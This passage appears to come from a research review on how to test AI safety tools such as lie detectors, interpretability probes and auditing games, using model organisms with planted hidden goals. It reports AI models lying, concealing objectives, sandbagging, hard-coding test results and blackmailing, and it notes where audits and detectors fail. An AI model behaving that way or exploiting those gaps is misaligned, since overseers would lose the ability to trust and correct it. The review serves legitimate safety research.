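Even a team that makes only one organism may have an easy test, because training a model on a single topic changes its activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms built on seven models. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they translated this difference into words, 20 to 80% of the words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The words for a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, included "culinary".

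The researchers then gave this information to an AI agent, which could also send each model up to five prompts. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the information did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. By contrast, the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no readable traces. A tool that reads activations could therefore do very well on these organisms and still miss a flaw from ordinary training.

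Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces came from overfitting to training data about a single topic, and found that mixing in unrelated text weakened them. Adding just one unrelated document for every ten about the planted fact made a large difference, though in some models mixing also weakened the planted belief.

Later work makes this remedy look less dependable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three harmless quirks into small models using seven methods, each adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

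The training method strongly affected how easy quirks were to find, but no ranking of methods held across quirks and base models. The closest thing to a consistent result was that quirks were hard to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data. The oracles also identified on average only 16.3% of quirks that a model had learned from another organism's outputs, compared with 41.1% for directly trained organisms. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in larger ones. Still, a tool's score on one kind of organism clearly depends as much on how the organism was made as on the tool.

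Planting a flaw can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed 11 earlier projects in *How to train your model organism*. All 11 reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the organism could still chat normally. When they tested one published set of organisms, its chat quality was 86% of the base model's. In that set, one interpretability tool worked better on organisms that had kept more of their abilities. So damage may make a tool look worse than it is, while traces make it look better, and a team can't assume that the two errors cancel.

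### Whether the model is lying at all

Lie detectors are also hard to test because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. A model fine-tuned to say the sky is green might believe it, or might say it as a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare the reflex to a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The owner wrongly concludes that the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may not have thought about the owner's beliefs.

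Prompting a model to lie raises similar doubts. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from an honesty benchmark in which it plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini's answer read like fiction and described its own ramrod posture. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part, as an actor does, without trying to deceive anyone. A detector of deceptive intent might then be right not to flag the answer, but the benchmark would count that as a miss. Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was so hard to talk out of this that they think the prompt had changed its belief about itself, in which case its answers were honest.

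Fine-tuning has the same problem, because researchers still have to find out what the fine-tuned model believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They checked some directly by asking for translations into languages such as French, whose grammar can reveal what the model assumes about the user's gender. One earlier organism, which was meant to secretly believe that the user was a woman, treated the user as a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own organisms acted on the planted belief in 60% or 78% of such cases, depending on the base model.

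This check limits the test to lies that somebody can already detect in some setting, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore excludes the most worrying lies, which nobody can yet detect in any setting.

### Detectors moved to other people's lies

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test lie detectors on lies they were not designed for. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test. The benchmark's standard probe is trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the probe performed close to chance on most of the datasets.

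*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested similar probes on four of the datasets, using the model Mistral Small 3.1. The table compares a linear probe trained on other data with one trained on half of the same dataset and tested on the rest. The second probe also had the advantage of using activations recorded after the model was asked in a follow-up question whether it had been deceptive.

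| The lie | AUROC, trained on other data | AUROC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a user with a harmful purpose | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.94 |

A team that built its own test from the same kind of data as its probe would have seen results like those in the right-hand column. Changing the layer did not help in general. Reading a deeper layer raised the first probe's score on the first dataset to 0.84 but lowered its score on the third to 0.31.

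But the right-hand column may overstate the second probe's performance. Al Zami and colleagues examined the last dataset for another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that 125 of its 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Sorting the responses by whether they denied knowing the answer, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. A probe trained on this dataset could therefore score well by recognising the words "I do not know".

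The same researchers nearly made this mistake with their own method, which detected lies using a direction computed from the model's activations while it played honest and deceptive characters. An earlier version had failed on the knowledge denials, so they added characters who deny what they know, and the score improved. They then looked only at Llama responses in which the lie and the honest denial were the same sentence. On those, none of their character-based directions, old or new, did better than random directions could. The detector had learned the wording of a denial from the new characters. If the researchers had stopped at the improved score, they would have reported progress on the hardest dataset in the benchmark.

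More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood detect sabotage and catch deception that the model does not put into words. Part of its evidence comes from model organisms with hidden goals, and that part depends on whether the organisms really have those goals.

### Auditing tools across many planted behaviours

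Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator one auditing tool at a time and let it make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. Averaged over tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on demonstrations and given the harsher training. Both groups had the same 14 hidden behaviours, so a team that had built only the easier group would have reported more than twice the success rate of a team that had built only the harder one.

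Tools that read or alter a model's activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the harsher training.

The researchers tried to keep tool development separate from testing by refining their tools on 12 models, covering six behaviours, and setting aside the other 44. However, the published results include those 12, and one of them supplies the paper's main example of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) helping. On a model that secretly opposes AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs without the SAE and in eight with it. This is weak evidence for SAEs because the researchers had used this model to develop the tool. All 12 models had also received the milder training against confession, so the tools may have performed poorly on the more harshly trained models partly because they were tuned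 on the milder ones.

### What a failed test can show

Researchers can defend artificial tests by arguing that a test can be useful without resembling reality. If a method fails where the answer is known and the flaw is unusually easy to find, it will probably fail on harder cases. The test can therefore refute a method, even if passing it wouldn't confirm that the method works.

Failing a test built by a detector's own developers can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 20% of proposed detectors would work on natural lies. Suppose also that 95% of these pass their developers' test, as do 60% of the others, because planted lies are easier to detect. A pass then raises the probability that a detector works from 20% to only 28%, while a failure lowers it to 3%.

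In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6, with the answer in square brackets, and supplied two replies. One was correct but in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the other was wrong but followed the instruction, "[11]". A probe that tracks truth should score the first higher. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes from earlier work usually scored the second higher, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, and the exception failed other tests. These probes were partly measuring whether a reply followed instructions, and that conclusion doesn't depend on what the model believes about arithmetic in real deployments.

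The researchers' own probe scored a perfect 1.00 on this test and on two similar ones. They call this unsurprising, since they had designed its training data to separate truth from the same confounding cues. It also did best on a larger set of role-play responses, scoring 0.976 against 0.901 for the best earlier probe. This is somewhat better evidence, although the same team built that set too. A high score on the small tests can mean little, since another probe, on a different model, was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 on the role-play responses.

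The defence holds only if a working method would pass the test. If a model organism produces falsehoods by reflex, a good detector of deliberate lies may find nothing to detect, and failing the test would not be evidence that the detector is bad. Cooney and colleagues think earlier negative results are as hard to interpret as positive ones because the models' beliefs were not verified.

### Making a home-built test more informative

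In the calculation above, a pass was weak evidence because so many useless detectors passed. If only 20% of useless detectors passed, a pass would raise the probability that a detector works to 54%. A team can lower that share by making the test harder to pass for the wrong reason.

Planting the same flaw in several ways makes a tool less likely to succeed by detecting traces of one training method. Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying the training objective, the data and the base model, while keeping the behaviour equally frequent so that no version is an easier test merely because it misbehaves more often. A team learns most if it develops its tool on some versions and tests it on the others.

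Fixing the test before building the method removes the temptation to retrain a test model until the detector works. Al Zami and colleagues did this for part of their study, setting 11 criteria before they evaluated a new version of one of their detectors, built from fresh questions. It met all of them. This kept the researchers from changing the criteria after seeing the results, but it didn't show how their method compared with others. That comparison came only from the data of an outside competition, where their main detector would have come 16th out of 30, behind an ordinary trained probe.

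Releasing the test, the models and the code lets other people find mistakes that the developers have no reason to look for. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues reran the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

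The most valuable addition to these tests is a case that nobody planted. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates lies prompted by an instruction from the few that models told without one. The detector distinguished prompted lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged just 9% of the spontaneous lies from a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% of those from a model with 70 billion. The samples were small, with 271 and 122 spontaneous lies respectively, but large enough to rule out performance close to that on prompted lies. Natural cases aren't automatically better, because they can be at least as hard to label, as Smith and colleagues point out.

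Teams can also measure how natural an organism looks, for example by checking whether its reasoning can be told apart from the base model's. Wang, Bau and Wallace propose several such measures, but warn that these are only proxies for realism and that researchers could over-optimise them too. There is already a hint of this problem in their results. Adding ordinary chat data, which is meant to hide the traces in an organism's activations, made the organism's written reasoning easier to tell from the base model's in all six comparisons.

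## Downstream tasks as a check on metrics

Researchers can check whether a method is useful by applying it to a downstream task, a task with its own measure of success, instead of building a test around the method. In *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability* (2025), Sam Marks adds that the task's goal must make no reference to interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit behind this behaviour" does not, because only an interpretability method could do it, so there is nothing simpler to compare the method with.

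Marks worries that an insight into a model may be illusory, or true but unimportant. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, looked convincing until researchers got equally convincing maps from an untrained network. Researchers tend to invent such checks only after new kinds of claims appear. A downstream task can expose an illusion without anyone predicting its form, because an illusory insight shouldn't improve performance on the task. As an example of an unimportant truth, Marks imagines discovering that GPT-2's internal vector for one phrase is 1.00001 times too long.

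An end-to-end test runs the whole process in which people would use a method and measures the final outcome. Suppose a detector catches 90% of sabotaged code changes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 100,000 changes are sabotage, it flags 90 of those along with 999 harmless changes. Reviewers who have time to read only 200 flagged changes, picked at random, will see about 17 of the 100 sabotaged ones. The success rate in an end-to-end test would therefore be about 17%, even though the detector catches 90% of sabotage. Such tests are slow and expensive, and a bad result doesn't show which step failed, so researchers still need internal metrics to find the fault.

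Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue in a position paper that the whole field should judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it enables elsewhere. According to the paper's companion guide, most existing work proposes only vague, untested actions.

### From a North Star to a proxy task

In its December 2025 scheme, Google DeepMind asks researchers to begin by explaining how their work could make advanced AI safer. They then choose a North Star, a goal that would bring that outcome closer, and translate it into a proxy task for today's models. A proxy task is much the same as a downstream task, but the team prefers "proxy" to remind researchers that the task isn't the goal. The team adds the North Star because a downstream task can confirm an insight that doesn't matter for safety.

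| North Star | Proxy task | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Find hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a model to have a known goal and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it | Searching the training data may be much easier than in a real case |
| Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that models tell unprompted, for example about having faked tests | The model may not be lying |
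| Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data | Put the cue in every training example and stop the model learning it without changing the data | Several methods and datasets failed first, so the success may be partly luck |
| Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress such behaviour in a current model | The intervention may change behaviour through side effects |

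Success on a good proxy task should change what a researcher believes about progress. DeepMind's team thinks lower reconstruction error doesn't meet this standard, because they see no clear ultimate goal that the error would track. Finding a model's hidden goal meets it more easily, although the team admits that some solutions amounted to a fancy search of the training documents.

The test works best if researchers apply it before they start, because after months of work on a task almost any success will seem important. They should also ask whether failure would lower their confidence, since otherwise the project can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

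A proxy task doesn't have to be a benchmark. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and researchers can test that prediction. DeepMind's team wants researchers to state such results without interpretability terms. It considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than a claim that an SAE feature is "causally meaningful".

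### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

DeepMind's team had already tested its own favoured method this way. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They chose a task on which they thought SAEs might have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the activations, so it can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to capture only the relevant concepts, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

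The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples, taking harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned others into innocent requests, for example by asking only for the text's word count. The test for unfamiliar prompts used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

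On Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, and did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

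Another comparison shows that a reconstruction score may not reveal the loss of information that matters mainly for unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The researchers trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on new prompts of familiar kinds, but by 0.048 on prompts of unfamiliar kinds.

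The experiment left almost no room for a positive result, because an SAE probe could at best have tied with a baseline that scored 0.999. It was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from data cleaning that relied on SAE features. While inspecting those features, the researchers had noticed that one of the best at separating the two datasets responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar cues before the main comparison.

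Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have performed poorly. The SAEs may instead have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, which better training could fix. Accidental cues may also have clean features, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not stop it from using those cues. An engineer who wants to detect harmful prompts today can use the linear probe without knowing which explanation is right.

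However, the linear probe may not succeed on every kind of unfamiliar input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) withheld some combinations of concepts from the training data, and both linear probes and SAEs failed to generalise to them.

### Four difficult conditions for probes

A single task could have been a bad choice for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification datasets, ranging from sentence grammar to whether a headline had made the front page. They expected SAEs to help most where an ordinary probe has trouble finding the right pattern, so they created four such conditions.

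| Condition | How the researchers created it | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | One class makes up 5 to 95% of examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels corrupted | No average improvement |
| Changed inputs | Translated prompts or altered names, in eight datasets | Often worse than the baseline |

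One study measured what a practitioner would gain from having sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes as an extra option for scarce data and unbalanced classes. The researchers trained five kinds of baseline classifier, picked the best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. An SAE probe that wins on validation data by luck will lower the test score, so the winner's curse doesn't count in favour of SAEs. With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

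In the other two conditions, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. An SAE feature can fail when the inputs change. For example, one feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature, though labeled "mentions of living rooms", did not respond to the French phrase.

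An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the activations at the last word. When they gave the baseline a learned way to combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, far below the roughly 50% expected if the two were equally good.

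The study's design has biases both for and against SAEs. The researchers used the layer of Gemma 2 9B on which the baselines did best, which may have put SAEs at a disadvantage. They also chose SAEs partly by their average test scores, which favours SAEs. Repeating the core experiments on a Llama model makes it less likely that the results were due to one set of SAEs. Still, this study and DeepMind's are not fully independent, since they share two authors and their main experiments used the same layer of the same model family with SAEs from the same collection.

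Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. About 14 months of improvement in the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity had brought little practical benefit for probing.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later used the same kind of check on its own new design, comparing it with a standard SAE whose reconstruction error was within about 0.3% of the new design's. On probes limited to five features, the new design's average AUROC was lower in all ten runs, by 0.001 to 0.007. This was a pilot with one pair of SAEs on a small model, so it is better evidence that the new design did not help here than that it does harm.

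### Where sparse autoencoders helped

SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. DeepMind's team credits them with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and counts the recovery of a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs and related methods. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses, but said linear probes and steering vectors beat SAEs when researchers already know the concept.

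*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) explains the difference by whether a concept is the input to a task or its output. Detecting harmful intent starts from a known concept, so people can label examples of it. A probe on the original activations then has an advantage, because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information. But a probe cannot list concepts that nobody has named. For example, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines to find which concepts predict how many readers engage with a headline, without proposing any concepts beforehand.

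Kantamneni and colleagues' work on flawed datasets partly supports this distinction. In a well-known grammar dataset, an SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that the dataset labelled as grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the original label for 25% of them. In another dataset, an SAE feature for punctuation separated AI-written text from human text, because the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space.

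The researchers later also found both flaws with logistic regression, and concluded that SAEs had no unique ability here. That conclusion is somewhat harsh, because they found the flaws with SAEs first and then looked for a baseline that could reproduce them, which is easier than discovering them. A fairer test would give two groups the same unfamiliar datasets, give SAEs to only one group, and count the flaws each group finds in a day.

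The distinction between known and unknown concepts also needs to be tested on new cases, because Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which experiments had succeeded. DeepMind's team mentions a possible exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, which is a known concept. But in that study, the SAE did worse than the method it was compared with when the data was only in English.

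### What the argument assumes

SAEs' poor results on these tasks justify investing less in them only if the tasks track what SAEs are for. Marks gives a reason to doubt this in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, arguing that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that people can readily detect from behaviour. Harmful intent is arguably such a problem, since labelled examples are easy to find, so poor results there are weaker evidence about how SAEs would do on problems for which nobody has labels.

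Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly hard to decide how far a result on one task should change their minds. A simple calculation shows why they gave more weight to the overall lack of successes. Suppose a valuable kind of SAE would beat the baselines on 30% of tasks, and a poor one on 5%. Someone who initially puts the probability that SAEs are valuable at 50% should lower it only to 42% after one defeat, but to 18% after five. This assumes the tasks are independent, so five studies of similar SAEs should count for less.

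The argument also depends on present models being similar to future ones. DeepMind's team thinks that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble current language models. For some problems, such as models that reason in vectors instead of words, the team thinks the available proxy tasks are so limited that researchers should usually wait.

A commenter on DeepMind's post gave an example of a task that could give misleading results. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is", partly because current models don't check for this trick. The commenter suggested testing it on a model organism that has learned about the trick, which might reverse the ranking of methods. The reply from DeepMind's side accepted using specially built models to test a particular prediction, but preferred problems in real models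 where they exist. Both approaches are reasonable, because natural problems make the test realistic today, while a built model can include a difference that researchers expect in later models.

A method can also be useful without its users understanding why it works. The steering vector that reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests came from a single pair of prompts, and DeepMind's team says the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening. Good understanding, in turn, may not produce a visible advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might help probes only mildly. They suggest testing this on models trained on board games, where researchers know the features. Until someone runs that test, failure on a probing task is good evidence that SAEs are a poor tool for probing, but much weaker evidence that they misdescribe the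 model.

### Overfitting the task

Researchers can overfit a proxy task as they can any other metric. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own study, which uses probing as a proxy for the general usefulness of SAEs. In an example from DeepMind's team, researchers wanted to show that SAE features tracked whether a model recognised a name, so they used the features to change whether it answered or said "I don't know". Many steering vectors could disturb that behaviour without having anything to do with recognition, so the team found the result persuasive only because researchers had found the features without reference to refusing.

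DeepMind's team advises researchers to keep asking how a task could diverge from the goal, what they would miss by focusing on it, and what happens on different data. Only the last question leads to a measurement. The advice does not answer Amer's question of how anyone would notice that a task had stopped tracking the goal.

A partial answer is to reserve a second task for the same North Star and decide beforehand what would count as a warning. In the harmful-intent study, for example, researchers could choose methods using one set of unfamiliar jailbreaks and hold out another. If a new method gains five points on the first set and nothing on the second, they have probably overfitted to the first. Both sets could still miss the same thing, such as harmful requests spread over a long conversation, so this check is better at detecting overfitting to one task than a bad choice of North Star.

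### Tasks at the end of a project

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, by contrast, picks an interesting question and tries many techniques until it understands what is going on, according to DeepMind's account. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for final validation but not particularly helpful during research. One project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening that direction made a model more resistant to jailbreaks.

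DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. It advises most researchers to limit free exploration to about two weeks and then look for a task that validates their findings. But Lindsey's approach has an advantage for anyone worried about Goodharting, because a task can serve as a held-out test only if it played no part in the research.

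A downstream task loses its advantage as a check if researchers keep exploring until it gives the result they expect. DeepMind's account of the work on Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests shows how easily this could happen. It calls optimising for misbehaviour itself "actively bad", but several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, so the researchers had to explore further. Anyone who tries vectors until blackmail appears may select one that causes blackmail directly. Choosing the vector by a separate measure of test recognition, before looking at the blackmail rate, would avoid this.

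### The case for basic science

Some researchers object to task-driven work because they think the largest advances come from curiosity. In a comment on DeepMind's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answers that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

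DeepMind's team agrees that part of the field should do basic science, though its members disagree about how much. The team wants more people to move to practical tasks because it believes researchers already favour curiosity-driven work more than its value justifies. It offers no data for this belief, and admits it has trouble telling whether the most ambitious kind of interpretability is overcrowded.

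The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends ambitious interpretability research in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He expects future AI to look very different from current models, so he thinks a fix that only passes today's tasks may fail without warning. People who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks give good feedback. Researchers could, for example, replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations of its features and see whether the model still performs well. He says every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics of this kind.

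If every method scores zero on a metric, the metric is hard to game but cannot help researchers choose between methods. Researchers therefore use weaker versions, as Gao acknowledges, which can have the same problems as reconstruction error and circuit faithfulness. He expects researchers to find flaws in each metric and replace it with a stricter one. His approach and DeepMind's could check each other. If a method scores better on Gao's metrics but never helps with a task, it may be describing something unimportant. A method that does help with a task may still stop working when the models change if it fails every test of understanding.

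## Separating the people who build a method from those who evaluate it

Even when researchers choose a good downstream task and strong baselines, they usually run the comparison themselves. They know their own method better than its rivals, and they want it to win. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters for one type of software used to clean up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In papers introducing new methods, the new method beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). When researchers who had developed neither method later compared the same pairs, the newer one won 64.3% of 77 comparisons.

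The newer methods were therefore better on average, but a win in the paper that introduced a method was very weak evidence of its quality, because nearly every such paper reported one. Part of the cause may be unintentional, since Buchka and colleagues point out that developers look for a bug when their own method does badly but accept a bad result from a competitor. Buchka's team did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. The gap in alignment research could be larger or smaller than the one they found.

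### Five kinds of separation

Bringing in other people is only one way to separate building from evaluation.

| Separation | How it works | Error it prevents | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Someone else tunes and runs the comparison | More careful tuning and debugging of the team's own method | Assumptions both groups share, such as trust in a flawed benchmark |
| Data | The evaluator keeps the test items secret | Fitting the method to particular items | Items that measure the wrong property |
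| Judge | A judge that played no part in development scores the outputs | Credit for fooling the first judge | Mistakes that both judges make |
| Incentives | The evaluator gains nothing from either result | Selective reporting, or giving up the search for faults too early | Honest mistakes |
| Time | The team fixes its predictions and analysis before seeing results | Choosing an analysis because of its result | A metric that was wrong from the start |

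A project can separate builders from evaluators in one way but not in others. An outside auditor who reruns the developer's own benchmark still uses the developer's data, and a company's internal red team still works for the same employer as the builders.

### A blind auditing game

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden objective, and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model an objective related to reward hacking, then trained the model to conceal it. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found the objective.

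Blinding matters because evidence looks much clearer to someone who already knows the answer. In automated audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are directly related to the flaw. Someone who had planted the flaw might have counted this as a success. The AI investigator, which didn't know about the flaw, asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

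The game by Marks and colleagues is good evidence that auditors can sometimes find a concealed objective, but weak evidence of how often they can. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. Because the only model had a concealed objective, the game could not measure how often auditors would report one in a model that had none.

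Blinding also did not guarantee that the task needed sophisticated tools. Semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning, was a good baseline when used on the model's training data. Marks concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than researchers had realised. The way the researchers planted the objective may have helped, since their work inspired the technique of training a model on documents that describe its own flaw, and a search can find such a description if it is in the training data. Search would be much less useful for a flaw that no document describes, and an outside evaluator who cannot see the data cannot use it.

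An audit's result can also depend on how much access the auditors have. In a later game, *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A company that grants only this access can therefore truthfully report that outside auditors found nothing.

### Scoring many submissions on one secret test

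An evaluator who keeps a test secret still reveals something about it with every score they report. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A team submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses all the answers in each set that scores below 50%, and combines the sets by majority vote. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test, but only 50% on new questions.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, limits how often teams can submit and how precisely it reports scores. It also ranks the final entries on a second secret set. That protects the final ranking, but scores on the public leaderboard can still be inflated. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simple rule for the public scores:

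1. Compare each new score with the team's best score so far.
2. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed margin, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With a margin of 5 points, the team in the example would learn almost nothing. If its first random set shows as 50%, the other 99 have about a 93% chance of all scoring 55% or below, in which case the team will see "50%" every time.

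For k submissions and n test items, Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the published best score differs from the true best by at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This guarantee holds even if the team bases each submission on all the earlier scores. The error grows only with the logarithm of k, whereas the worst-case error under Kaggle's practice grows with √k, so the evaluator can allow a very large number of submissions. However, because of the cube root, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many items. The guarantee also weakens if one team uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the evaluator has to know who is submitting.

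The worst case isn't typical. When Blum and Hardt applied their rule to the submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's, because the competitors had overfitted very little. The rule protects mainly against teams that try very many variants or deliberately exploit the scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, solve a more general problem, in which an analyst wants to check many results and not only the best one. The analyst can see a training set but not the holdout set. For each query, such as a classifier's accuracy, their "reusable holdout" follows this rule:

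1. Compute the result on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the rule adds random noise, report the training result.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout result with a little noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst whose results hold up on the holdout set learns only that they held up, and gets more information from the set only if they have overfitted. The budget limits how often that can happen.

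Dwork and colleagues showed the danger of using a holdout set to choose features. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets. Its accuracy was over 63% on the ordinary holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Their reusable holdout method prevented this error. A researcher who selects SAE features or probe directions by checking them against the test data would make the same mistake, even if the final classifier never trained on that data.

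The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget B runs out. For m queries, the holdout set needs a number of items proportional to

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. However, the constants are so large that for 1,000 queries, a budget of 10 and answers within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 17 million items. The method worked in the experiment with only 10,000 items, but with settings that the proof does not cover.

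Safety tests often have only a few hundred items, so neither theorem gives a useful guarantee for them. The rules may still help in practice. A team that repeatedly tunes its method against a small test could hide any gain below a set margin from itself, which would keep it from chasing small improvements that are due to luck. Both proofs also assume that the test items come from the same distribution as the cases that matter, and they don't protect against a judge with a blind spot or a model that recognises the test.

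### Lessons from protein structure prediction

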